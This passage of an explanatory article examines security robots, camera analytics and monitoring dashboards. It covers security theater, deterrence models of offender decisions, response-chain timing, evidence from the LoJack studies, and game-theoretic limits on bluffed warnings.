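# Security Robots, Camera Analytics and Dashboards: Deterrence by Presence and the Economics of Security Theater

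## What these products are and what "security theater" means

Security robots, camera analytics and monitoring dashboards are products that businesses, campuses and police forces buy to reduce crime on a site. They use artificial intelligence to watch a place or to sort what its sensors pick up, and very few of them can physically stop anyone. Their value therefore depends largely on whether offenders believe that somebody will come, and whether the people who use the place or pay for its protection believe that somebody is looking after it. Criminologists and security engineers were arguing about how much such beliefs are worth long before security robots existed.

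The best-known patrol robot is the K5, from the American company Knightscope. It patrols parking lots and campuses at walking pace, on a path the company sets for each site. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force*, a sales page, lists all-round video, thermal imaging, a licence-plate reader, two-way audio, broadcast messages and four strobe lights "for deterrence". Nothing on the list would let the machine hold a person or block a door. Knightscope's K5 brochure lists "mobile physical deterrence" first among the benefits. The newsroom Proof News found at least 21 security robot systems in use across the United States over the past decade, according to WKNO's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

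Camera analytics is software that checks video from a site's existing cameras for something specific. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* describes a typical product, which scans live video for visible guns. An analyst checks each hit, and confirmed threats trigger alerts to the site's staff and the police. The analysts are military and law-enforcement veterans who work around the clock, and ZeroEyes (2026) stresses that the software detects only guns and does not recognise faces.

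A dashboard gathers all of this onto one screen. Axon, a supplier of police equipment, sells a system called Fusus that combines video from existing cameras, officers' body-worn cameras and drones for a police control room, according to a talk by the product's manager reported in Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026). Motorola Solutions has a similar interface that shows camera feeds, incident data and the positions of patrols on one map. The product families overlap in practice. For example, Knightscope has its own dashboard, Signals, which shows a live three-dimensional model of the site with every robot, sensor and guard on it.

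### Feeling secure and being secure

Critics often dismiss such products as security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003). In the original passage, which Barry Popik's *Security Theater* reproduces, Schneier says a good countermeasure should make people both secure and feel secure. He describes those that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" as "palliative at best".

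The phrase spread because of the airport rules introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The *Toronto Star* was quoting it by September 2003. In July 2007 Kip Hawley, then head of the US agency that screens air passengers, used it to explain why the agency was dropping most of its ban on cigarette lighters. The security trade now applies the word "theater" to its own AI products. Carnevale (2026), in *AI in Security*, used the headline to tell buyers to pay for capability and not for theater.

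Schneier defined security theater by its purpose in 2007 and by its effect in 2009. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) described it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example was a radio tag that a maternity ward fastened to each newborn's ankle, which set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby through the door. Without claiming that the tag failed to work, he called it theater because abduction was so rare, at about one baby in 375,000, that the tag's main use was to calm parents. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defined theater as measures that make people feel more secure but do nothing to improve their security, which probably excludes the ankle tag. Effect is the better test for a commercial product because outsiders can measure crime but can only guess at motives.

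Both wordings depend on the distinction between being secure and feeling secure. *The Psychology of Security* (Schneier, 2007) argues that the reality of security is a matter of probability, based on how likely each harm is and how much a countermeasure reduces that likelihood. Insurers routinely calculate both. The feeling is a psychological reaction to risks and countermeasures, and a person can have either without the other. *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) points out that a seller can therefore make customers feel safer by making them safer and hoping they notice, or by giving them only the feeling and hoping they don't realize they are no safer.

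In his account, people do notice, provided they have enough good and bad examples and emotion does not cloud their judgment. He thought burglar alarms met these conditions because society can watch burglary rates. A new antiterrorism system does not meet them if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced.

A single parking lot is closer to the terrorism case than it looks. Suppose a lot averages one break-in a year, and break-ins arrive independently of one another. It will then go a whole year without one about 37% of the time ($e^{-1}$), robot or no robot. A manager who sees a clean year after the robot's arrival has learned very little. (Schneier has also defended some theater, for cases where people feel less safe than they are.)

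### Four jobs and three audiences

A security product can do any of four jobs. It can deter people from offending by convincing them that an offence is too risky or too unlikely to succeed. It can detect an offence under way, and it can intervene to interrupt one. It can also reassure people, which changes how safe they feel without necessarily changing how safe they are.

Cameras and robots are poor at intervening, so if they prevent crime, they must do so mostly by influencing people's decisions. Painter and Tilley noted that cameras and street lighting are not physical barriers, and that any crime they prevent is prevented by leading people to commit fewer offences. Deterrence by presence means that the mere sight of a guard, camera or machine has this effect, whether or not it can act.

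The jobs are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, a study for the British Home Office, listed nine ways in which closed-circuit television might reduce car crime. In the more obvious ones, an operator spots a thief and sends a guard, or a thief hears about the cameras and stays away. The thief who stays away may steal on another street instead. This is called displacement, which means that the offence moves to another place, time or target.

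Tilley also lists ways cameras could reduce car park crime by changing what drivers do. Cameras may reassure drivers, so that more of them use the car park and their presence deters thieves. Camera signs may also make drivers feel less safe by reminding them that their cars are vulnerable, so that they lock the doors and hide their valuables. Phillips, who summarises the list, notes that several mechanisms can operate at once, so a fall in crime after cameras are installed does not show which mechanisms caused it.

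Security theater has three audiences: offenders, the people being protected, and the buyer, along with the insurers and courts that may later judge the buyer's conduct. Not every product reaches all three. Everybody in a parking lot can see a robot. Someone carrying a gun into a building may not know that software is scanning the video, so gun detection can deter only if someone advertises it. The dashboard is in a control room, where managers see it but offenders don't.

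Vendors know about the third audience, the people who pay for, insure or oversee security rather than those it is meant to deter. Knightscope promises on its sales page that "Your CFO can defend the invoice", and adds that the insurer can underwrite the programme and the board can read the quarterly report.

Lawsuits give buyers a solid reason to care about appearances. Schneier's maternity ward could have shown a jury that abductions were too rare to justify the tags, but the other side would have put a weeping mother on the stand. He concluded that theater gives real protection against such a lawsuit. Security Management's *Behind the Façade* describes the case of a man who was shot by a robber in 2012 in the parking lot of an Atlanta pharmacy, where he had arranged to sell an iPad. The jury awarded him nearly $43 million against the pharmacy, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld the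 verdict in 2021. Nobody can know whether a patrol robot would have deterred the gunman, but the pharmacy could have cited it in court as a security measure.

### Why "theater" and "deterrent" are not opposites

Deterrence depends on what offenders believe rather than on what the equipment can do, so products can't be sorted into real ones that deter and fake ones that only comfort people.

A dummy camera is the simplest case, a bluff with no effective response behind it. If a thief mistakes it for a real camera and leaves, the cars are safer, so the dummy is not theater when judged by its effect. It becomes theater when customers believe it is real but thieves don't. A working camera deters no one if thieves overlook it or assume nobody is watching, although the recording may help convict someone later.

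Schneier's favourite example of security theater is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns. He objected that they lacked the training to improve security at the checkpoints or even to serve as a useful extra pair of eyes. That rules out detection, and largely rules out intervention, but the example is less clear-cut than he suggests because the troops could still have deterred attackers. An attacker who didn't know the guns were empty would have had to plan around armed soldiers, though someone ready to die in the attempt might not have cared.

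Businesses that deceive customers with dummy cameras may face lawsuits. FindLaw's *For Businesses, 'Dummy' Security Cameras May Pose Legal Risks* warns that someone attacked in a lot with a dummy camera could argue in court that the camera gave a false sense of security. Practitioners disagree about how real this risk is. The consultant Simon Lambert told SourceSecurity (2014) that he had come to suspect the stories of such lawsuits were a longstanding myth.

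Offenders' beliefs about risk also change over time. Tilley expected that where cameras raise the perceived risk but not the real one, many offenders will eventually realize they can safely resume offending, unless something periodically renews their fear. A dummy camera can therefore start as a deterrent and become theater. Deterrence can also continue for a time after the visible presence has gone, which is called residual deterrence.

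Engineers who protect high-value sites put little weight on deterrence. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports that Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection, sees little value in deterrence for securing an asset. She wants a system that is likely to detect an attacker and then delays them long enough for a response. *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2013), training material for sites that hold nuclear and radiological material, says that the effectiveness of deterrence is hard to measure or predict, and that deterrence leaves open what happens if the adversary is not deterred.

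Much of this disagreement stems from differences in what is at stake. A measure that deters nine in ten thieves would be very successful in a parking lot but inadequate at a nuclear site, where one undeterred thief is a disaster.

### The response chain

Even a deterrent that works by appearance borrows its credibility from what would happen if someone ignored it. The response chain is the series of steps from an offence to its interruption: detection, verification, dispatch, arrival and action. Sandia's engineers treat it as a race. The clock starts at the first alarm. Let $t_v$ be the time to verify the alarm, $t_d$ the time to dispatch someone, $t_a$ the time for that person to arrive and act, and $T$ the time the offender still needs. The defence wins only if

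$$t_v + t_d + t_a < T.$$

Locks, walls and distance help by raising $T$, but only if they slow the offender after the alarm. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) states the rule as "There is no delay without detection". If an intruder spends an hour cutting through a fence that has no sensor, that hour gives the defenders no extra time to respond.

Suppose a thief smashes a car window and needs another 60 seconds to grab a bag. An analyst confirms the alarm in 20 seconds, calling the guard takes 40 seconds, and the guard needs four minutes to get there, for a total of five minutes. Even if every component works as advertised and better software cuts the analyst's time to 2 seconds, the thief will have left with the bag before the guard arrives.

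Any of these steps can also fail outright, so the chance of interrupting an offence is the product of the chances of success at each step. If detection, verification and dispatch each succeed nine times in ten, given that the previous step succeeded, and the guard then arrives in time in half of cases, guards interrupt about 36% of offences ($0.9^3 \times 0.5$).

Verification is the step buyers most easily forget. In the words of Sandia's training material, "an alarm without assessment is not detection", because until someone looks, nobody knows whether the sensor picked up a burglar or a cat. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything a detector examines. As Schneier observed in *Beyond Fear*, real attackers are rare, so a security system mostly deals with innocent people, and its false alarms fall on them.

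The commercial products cover different parts of the chain. ZeroEyes advertises alerts "often in a matter of seconds", but that is the time from detection to alert and doesn't include the drive to the scene. Knightscope divides its service into seven levels. Machines handle the first three, remote staff verify events and make decisions at the next two, and guards on site and the police handle the last two. The automated voice warning comes at level three, before anyone has looked at what triggered it.

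## How a visible guard changes an offender's decision

Thieves who see a patrol robot in a parking lot don't know how long a response would take, so they can only guess how likely they are to get caught and weigh that against whatever is in the cars. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015) express this decision as a single inequality in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*. They were writing about police patrols, but they also mention alarms, lighting and closed-circuit television as ways to make a target riskier, so the same reasoning applies to a robot.

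### The most risk an offender will accept

In the model, an offence is attractive when

$$G - p_a \, p_{s|a} \, S - C > K.$$

$G$ is what the offender expects to gain, which is mostly loot but can include the thrill. $p_a$ is the probability of apprehension if the offender goes ahead, and $p_{s|a}$ is the probability of punishment once apprehended. $S$ is the total harm of that punishment as the offender sees it, from prison time to the anger of relatives. $C$ covers drawbacks that don't depend on punishment, such as shame or a victim who fights back. $K$ is the smallest profit that makes the offence worth the trouble, and it is higher for people who can get good legal work.

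Moving $C$ and $K$ to the other side and dividing by $p_{s|a}S$ gives the highest apprehension risk the offender will accept, $p_a^*$:

$$p_a < p_a^* = \frac{G - C - K}{p_{s|a}\,S}.$$

Suppose a thief expects to make \$500 from breaking into a car and would count the punishment as a loss of \$5,000. Half of arrests lead to punishment, other costs are \$50, and the thief wants at least \$100 of profit. The threshold chance of arrest is then $350 / 2{,}500$, or 14%.

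If a robot in the lot raises the risk of apprehension from 5% to 10%, the thief's expected profit falls from \$325 to \$200. That is still above the \$100 threshold, so the robot doesn't deter this type of thief. If a robot raises the risk from 10% to 15%, the profit falls from \$200 to \$75 and the thief leaves. Both robots add five percentage points of risk, but only the second prevents a theft. Buyers don't know the starting risk or the thieves' threshold, so they can't predict which result they will get.

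Real offenders don't share one threshold. Nagin and colleagues also worked out a version in which thresholds vary, and in that version crime falls gradually as risk rises instead of dropping all at once. The first robot would deter thieves whose limit lies between 5% and 10%, and each further increase in risk would deter a few more. The greater the variation, the more presence it takes to stop crime at a place completely, because a few people will accept very high risks. Nagin and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the model's parameters from data, so the model, including the 14% figure, is useful mainly for reasoning about which measures could work and why.

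The inequality also assumes that thieves who get caught keep the \$500. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) uses a similar model in which the thief gets paid only if the theft succeeds. That change lowers the threshold here only slightly, from 14% to about 12%, because the punishment is so much larger than the loot. It matters far more when the punishment is mild. If $S$ were only \$500, the original formula would give a threshold above 100%, so even certain capture would deter nobody. If thieves also lost the loot when caught, the threshold would be about 47%. Private guards cannot sentence anyone, so much of their deterrent effect may come from spoiling the theft.

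### Certainty and severity

Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. The two are far from equal in practice, even though on paper doubling the punishment reduces an offender's expected profit by exactly as much as doubling the risk of apprehension.

The evidence on whether harsher punishment deters crime comes from places where the law suddenly threatened some people with much more punishment than others. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records and sought far longer sentences than state law allowed, with no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely dropped at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, but it took the threat of 25 years or more in prison.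 People with two strikes, who faced that sentence for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.

Short punishments can work well if they are nearly certain. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term strongly motivated people to pay. Nagin interprets these results as a sign of diminishing returns, with the first weeks of punishment deterring people and the twentieth year adding little. An arrest also has consequences of its own, including disapproval from friends and family and lost standing at work, whatever sentence follows.

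This favors anyone selling a guard or a robot, since neither can lengthen a sentence but both can influence $p_a$, and perhaps $p_{s|a}$ if they record good evidence. In the example, footage that raised the chance of punishment after arrest from 50% to 70% would lower the thief's threshold from 14% to 10%. However, Nagin warns that the research supporting the deterrent effect of certainty is almost exclusively about apprehension, so there is much weaker evidence that a camera deters crime if it only helps prosecutors after an arrest.

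### Why arrests are a bad measure of deterrence

Police act as sentinels when their presence prevents an offence, and as apprehension agents when they catch the offender afterwards, which may discourage later crimes. Nagin considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. In one of his examples, German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark in September 1944. Robbery and other street crimes then rose sharply, while fraud changed less. This is what one would expect if visible patrols had been holding street crime down, since they do little to deter fraud.

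The two roles depend on each other. In the model, a target's $p_a$ is the long-run share of offences against it that would end in an arrest. If police stop catching people, $p_a$ falls and their presence deters less.

When a sentinel deters a crime, there is nothing to count, so managers tend to count arrests. A common measure is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that end in an arrest. Nagin and colleagues show with a worked example how badly this rate can mislead. They assume that easy targets are scarcer than risky ones, partly because owners protect what is valuable and thieves soon take what nobody protects. In one version of the model, the share of targets with an apprehension risk below $x$ is $x^3$. If offenders accept risks up to 40%, they hit $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of all targets. The average risk across those targets, and therefore the clearance rate, is 30%.

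Now suppose the police find a tactic that raises the risk of arrest above 40% for every target where it was between 30% and 40%. Offenders are left with $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of targets, so crime falls by more than half. The clearance rate also falls, from 30% to 22.5%, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve. Total arrests drop by about two thirds, so a police chief judged on arrests would appear to have failed despite the fall in crime.

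It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a rise in arrests as a success. The robot that raised the risk of arrest from 5% to 10% deterred nobody, so a lot with 100 thefts a year would still have 100, while arrests would rise from 5 to 10. The vendor could truthfully report that arrests had doubled.

### When perceived risk doesn't follow actual risk

Offenders act on the risk they perceive, but Pickett and Roche (2016) argue in *Arrested Development* that perceived risk does not follow actual risk as well as the model assumes. By their account, several studies had compared the two and none found any relationship. One of the main studies was a 2005 survey of a large, nationally representative sample of adults in big urban counties. Kleck (2016), who helped run the survey, describes it in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* and calls the assumption of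 a close link almost certainly wrong. Without that link, police could raise the actual risk of arrest and offenders might never notice.

The best reply is that those studies used a poor measure of actual risk, each county's clearance rate (its ratio of arrests to known crimes). Pogarsky and Loughran (2016), in *The Policy-to-Perceptions Link in Deterrence*, say that this figure is uninformative in deterrence research, and the worked case above shows why. A county whose police are excellent sentinels can have a low clearance rate. If its residents correctly believed that crime there was risky, researchers who compared their survey answers with that rate would judge them badly mistaken.

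Nagin (2016), in *What We've Got Here Is Failure to Communicate*, added that people's perceptions of risk can be biased without being detached from reality, and that models like his are meant to be "used not believed". Braga and Apel (2016), in *And We Wonder Why Criminology Is Sometimes Considered Irrelevant*, dismissed the survey studies as few and seriously flawed, and pointed to the much larger number of controlled evaluations in which targeted policing reduced crime. Pickett and Roche objected in *A Few Clarifying Comments on Pickett and Roche (2016)* that a very weak link between real and perceived risk, even if it exists, would not be enough to support the theory. They were also uneasy that a deliberately simplified model came with such strong advice on reorganising the police.

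The surveys cast little doubt on the claim that a visible guard deters crime. Most adults have no reason to know their county's arrest rate, but a thief in a parking lot can see whether a guard is there. The surveys cast more doubt on the assumption that a better response will deter more crime by itself. If a company halves the time its guards take to arrive, the real risk of being caught goes up, but thieves may have no way of finding out.

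A security robot deters thieves only by raising their estimate of the risk of being caught. Suppose thieves stop stealing once they put that risk at 14%. If a robot and its guards raise the actual risk from 10% to 15%, but thieves' estimates rise only to 11%, they keep stealing, and the owner has paid for protection that deters nobody. If the robot doesn't change the actual risk, but its lights and cameras raise thieves' estimates from 10% to 15%, the thieves leave. A vendor who wants deterrence may therefore get more from brighter strobe lights than from faster guards, at least until thieves learn that the actual risk hasn't changed.

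People may not see a robot as much of a guard. In *Reducing deviant consumer behaviour with service robot guardians*, Dootson, Greer and colleagues (2023) asked 553 US residents how likely they would be to misbehave in a hypothetical scenario where a self-service machine, a robot or a human employee served them. Robots that seemed more human discouraged misbehaviour better than the self-service machine, but not as well as human staff. These were service robots rather than security robots, and people don't always do what they say they would.

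In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues left out a plate of food marked "reserved" and compared how passers-by behaved with no observer, a human observer or a robot. The robot drew more attention than the human and people suspected it of monitoring them, yet they took more snacks with the robot there. The human observer made people act more honestly. In the inequality, a human may raise $C$ as well as $p_a$, because stealing in front of someone is embarrassing. A robot can attract attention without causing that embarrassment. Taking a snack carries almost no punishment, though, so the experiment is better evidence about shame than about fear of arrest.

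### Visible and hidden protection

Visible protection encourages displacement, because a thief who sees a robot in one lot can also see that the lot across the street has none. When protection is hidden, thieves can't tell which targets have it and have to be wary of all of them. The best-known test of this idea involved LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. The car has no sticker advertising the device, so LoJack does not make that particular car any less likely to be stolen.

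Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, saw that this made LoJack unusually easy to study, because any drop in the overall theft rate had to be a benefit that LoJack buyers shared with everyone else. LoJack launched in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached other cities at different times because it needed police cooperation in each new market. According to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides about the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, police and the age of the population.

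*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that every three LoJacks installed in central cities eliminated an estimated one car theft a year. Thefts fell less in the rest of the state. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles, but crime was changing quickly at the time, so these declines can't be attributed entirely to LoJack.

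The effect was large even though only about 2% of cars had the device five years after it entered a market. The added risk in a single theft was tiny, probably too small to deter many thieves. But the risk adds up for a "chop shop", a garage that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have LoJack and a shop handles 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that at least one of them leads police to the shop is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%. At 100 cars it is 95%. NBER credits LoJack with the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone, and reports that the arrest rate for stolen cars with the device was three times as high as for those without. Some of the fall in theft may therefore have come from putting thieves and their customers out of business rather than from deterring them.

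Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an extra LoJack, a hidden car tracker, was as much as 15 times its social cost. The buyer received less than 10% of the total benefit, so people bought far too few of them. A visible device has the opposite problem. Its owner benefits when thieves go elsewhere but doesn't bear the losses from the thefts they commit there, which gives businesses a reason to prefer protection thieves can see.

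Mexico is a useful comparison because thieves there could tell which cars had LoJack. From 2001, Ford installed it free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) analysed insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. The study compared each group of cars with its own earlier trend, rather than using cars elsewhere as a control group, because thieves might have moved on to those cars. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction was displacement. The study found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models.

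So even visible protection prevented far more theft than it moved elsewhere, at least for cars, where thieves often want parts for a particular model. (The 2008 working paper found that most of the thefts moved, but the published estimates replaced those figures.) A thief who will take any bag from any back seat can easily switch to the lot across the street.

Ford paid for the first year of LoJack service, after which owners could renew for about \$100 a year. Only about 40% of the cars still had coverage by the time they were three years old, yet Gonzalez-Navarro also found in the working paper that thefts were still reduced by roughly as much as when every car had it. Thieves seem to have relied on the model's reputation for having LoJack, even after many of the cars had lost coverage.

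## How often a warning can be a bluff and still deter

A security manager could try to reproduce the effect of LoJack's reputation in Mexico by warning far more thieves than the guards could catch. Game theory implies a limit to this, which depends on how often a response is actually available and how much an offender stands to lose relative to the possible gain.

### Announcing air marshals who may not be aboard

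Researchers often model security as a game in which the defender first commits to a random schedule of guards. The attacker then learns the odds that each target is guarded and picks the best target. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) traces the popularity of this model to deployments such as ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) added a second stage. When the attacker approaches a target, the defender, who knows where the guards are that day, can send a warning that may or may not be true.

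In the paper's example, nine air marshals protect 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a marshal 45% of the time. An attacker gains 1 by attacking a flight without a marshal and loses 1 by attacking a flight with one. The defender loses 2 if the attack succeeds and gains 1 if a marshal stops it. If the attacker doesn't attack, both sides get 0.

The attacker's average payoff from an attack is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$, which is small but positive, so the attacker goes ahead. The defender's average payoff is $0.55 \times (-2) + 0.45 \times 1 = -0.65$. A tenth marshal would reduce the attacker's expected gain to zero.

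Now suppose the captain can announce that a marshal is aboard, and does so on every flight that has one and on 9 out of every 11 flights that don't. Passengers then hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true on exactly half of those. An attacker who hears it has an expected gain of zero, and Xu and colleagues assume that such an attacker gives up. (If the captain bluffed slightly less often, that assumption wouldn't be needed.) On the other 10% of flights, the attacker knows from the silence that there is no marshal, and the defender loses 2. The defender's average payoff improves from −0.65 to −0.2 with no extra marshals.

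The attacker is no worse off, because a sure gain of 1 on 10% of flights is worth 0.1 on average. The announcements only prevent attacks from which the attacker would have gained nothing on average and the defender would have lost 0.5 each. This is possible because the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In a zero-sum game, where whatever one side loses the other gains, Xu and colleagues prove that such warnings don't help the defender. Parking lots are far from zero-sum. A thief may break an expensive window to take a cheap bag, and an arrest hurts the thief much more than it benefits the owner of the lot.

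### The limit on bluffing

The same reasoning gives a limit for any site. Let $z$ be the probability that an effective response is available on a given occasion. An offender gains $g$ if there is no response and loses $l$ if there is one. The defender warns whenever a response is available, and also bluffs on a share $q$ of all occasions. An offender who ignores a warning then expects to gain

$$\frac{q\,g - z\,l}{z + q}.$$

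The warning deters only if this is zero or less, so

$$q \le \frac{z\,l}{g}.$$

Bluffs also can't exceed $1 - z$, the share of occasions when there is no response.

Suppose a response is available 10% of the time, and a thief who meets one loses four times the gain $g$ from a successful theft. The manager can then bluff on up to 40% of all occasions and still deter thieves. At that limit, true warnings and bluffs together deter thieves 50% of the time, compared with 10% if the manager never bluffs. Without warnings, a thief would expect to gain $0.9g - 0.1 \times 4g = 0.5g$ and would always go ahead.

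In this example, four out of five warnings are false. The largest share that can be false is $l/(g+l)$, which doesn't depend on the number of guards. Hiring more guards lets a manager warn thieves more often, but at least one in five warnings still has to be true.

Bluffing as often as the limit allows is risky for a manager who has to guess how much thieves have to lose. If the ratio of loss to gain is actually three, a thief who ignores every warning in this example expects to gain $0.4g - 0.3g = 0.1g$ from doing so, averaged over all occasions. Thieves would therefore ignore every warning, including the true ones. A manager who bluffed on only 30% of occasions would deter thieves 40% of the time whether the ratio was three or four. Real thieves differ, so deterrence would decline gradually, but it is still safer to bluff too little than too much.

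### Signals that are always on

A patrol robot's strobe lights flash whether or not a guard is free to come. A thief who sees them learns nothing new about the chance of a response, which is still $z$. The lights are a warning on every occasion, so the share of bluffs is $1 - z$, and this stays within the limit only if

$$z \ge \frac{g}{g + l}.$$

The threshold is 20% in the parking lot example. A thief who knows the real figure is 10% will ignore the lights, and one who knows it is 30% would have stayed away without them. A permanent signal therefore never changes a fully informed offender's decision, whereas selective warnings backed by the same guards could deter thieves half the time.

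Many products rely on permanent signals. Twin Cities Business' *The Lot Cop Is Watching* describes camera trailers that "twinkle blue" in parking lots and on sidewalks. Wight (2026), in *Parking Lot Surveillance Towers*, a post for the vendor LVT, says that the mast, lights, cameras and speaker signal to would-be offenders that someone is watching the lot. This could inform a thief who didn't know the lot was watched, or help one choose between lots if those with trailers tend to have better guards. But because the lights are always on, a thief can't learn from them whether a guard is available tonight.

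Almost every thief may still hear the warning even if the speaker gives it only when a sensor detects someone. Suppose the sensor detects nine thieves in ten, and guards respond in time to one in ten of all thieves. A thief who hears the warning then faces a risk of $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%, which is still well below 20%. To deter informed thieves, the manager would sometimes have to keep the speaker silent when no guard was free, which would be hard to explain to a customer whose car was robbed while it was silent.

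Managers would also be tempted to break the policy by warning every thief instead of only some, because a bluff takes almost no effort on any given night. Xu and colleagues reply that attackers would stop trusting a defender who did this. That is a good reason for restraint if attackers watch the defender for a long time, as the model assumes. It is a weaker reason in a parking lot, where a thief may hear only a few warnings and can't easily check how many are true. The model also assumes that attackers can't see whether a target is protected, so it doesn't apply to a thief who can see that the guard's booth is empty.

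### What people do when warnings may be false

The bluff limit assumes that offenders know the odds and act on them rationally. Cooney, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested this with an online game. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to play employees stealing data from company computers. On each turn, a player chose one of six computers, knowing the reward, the penalty and how often security analysts monitored it. Sometimes the player then saw a warning that an analyst was monitoring the computer, and decided whether to attack or withdraw. Everyone played four rounds of 25 turns.

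*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the same game, with about 100 players in each version. Under the policy that Xu and colleagues designed for rational attackers, warnings appeared on about two thirds of turns, and half of them were true. Rational players would have withdrawn at every warning and attacked on only 33% of turns. The real players attacked on 79.4%. Players attacked on 98.4% of turns when the game never showed warnings, so the warnings deterred some attacks, but players ignored nearly three quarters of them. In another version, each warning included the percentage of the time it was false for that computer, and players still attacked on 81.1% of turns.

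Cooney and colleagues suspected that players were seeing too many warnings. They first changed only the share of warnings that were false, but their algorithm showed even more warnings, and the defender did worse than under the original policy. They then cut true and false warnings in the same proportion, which left each warning as credible as before.

In the parking lot, cutting warnings by a quarter would reduce true ones from 10% to 7.5% of occasions and bluffs from 40% to 30%. On the remaining 2.5%, a guard would be ready but the thief would hear no warning. This would deter rational thieves 37.5% of the time instead of 50%. But the human players heeded more of the warnings they saw when there were fewer, and the defender did significantly better against them over the whole game.

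But fewer warnings also meant more turns without one, and players attacked on over 96% of those turns. The defender therefore had to balance how often warnings appeared against how often players would heed them. To find the best frequency for each computer, Cooney and colleagues trained models on 17,786 decisions players made after seeing a warning. The best frequency was close to the original for a computer with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, and closer to half for a more tempting but riskier computer with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 9.

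The neural-network version beat the original policy in all four rounds. In the last round it showed warnings roughly as often as the original policy, but players had seen fewer of them earlier and were now more likely to heed them. Cutting all warnings by a quarter did worse than the original policy in that round, because it left too many turns without a warning.

Players earned only two cents a point, so getting caught cost them at most 20 cents, and withdrawing from an attack meant giving up the fun part of the game. Real thieves may take warnings much more seriously. The finding that people ignore warnings when there are too many is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

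### Warnings from sensors that miss people

In *To Signal or Not To Signal*, Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the defender's sensors can miss an attacker. They had worked with Air Shepherd, which flies drones with thermal cameras over South African parks at night to look for poachers. A drone can't stop a poacher, but it can alert rangers and turn on its lights to suggest that rangers are nearby. The detection software can miss people, especially under trees.

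If a drone's lights come on only after a detection, a poacher who sees a dark drone can infer that it has probably missed him. This made the drones a weakness in simulations by Bondi and colleagues. When the defender's strategy ignored missed detections, the place poachers preferred to attack had a drone 68% of the time on average, compared with 19% when the strategy allowed for them.

Under the better strategy, the drone sometimes turns on its lights when the software has detected nobody. Rangers also check important places without waiting for an alert. A poacher therefore can't assume that a dark drone means nobody is coming, or that a lit one has detected him.

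Bondi and colleagues compared the two strategies on 20 randomly generated maps, each with ten places to protect, one patroller and three drones. As the share of poachers that the drones missed rose from 0 to 90%, the defender's expected payoff fell by 12% with the strategy that allowed for the misses and by 210% with the one that ignored them. (A payoff can fall by more than 100% because it can be negative.) Poachers can also fail to see the lights. As the rate of that error rose from 0 to 90%, the payoff fell by 1% with the strategy that allowed for it and by 18% with the one that ignored it.

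In a simulation of a real park with three drones, one patroller and a 30% miss rate, a strategy that ignored the misses did worse than having no drones, while one that allowed for them made the drones worth having. But better strategy can't fully make up for bad sensors. In tests on random maps, drones were more useful than an extra patroller when they missed 30% of poachers, but less so when they missed 80%.

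These results come from simulations in which poachers, unlike the players in the online game, know the defender's strategy and respond to it perfectly. The simulations also leave out false alarms, on the grounds that people can check the video. Even so, a parking lot speaker has the same weakness as the drone. If it always sounds when the sensor detects someone, an experienced thief who hears nothing can assume that nobody has noticed.

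### How offenders learn that a device is harmless

Most thieves don't know the odds of a response and have to learn them from experience or from other thieves. *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2022) notes that "a total lack of response after a signal would render it meaningless". How soon thieves notice that no one responds depends on what they believed at the start.

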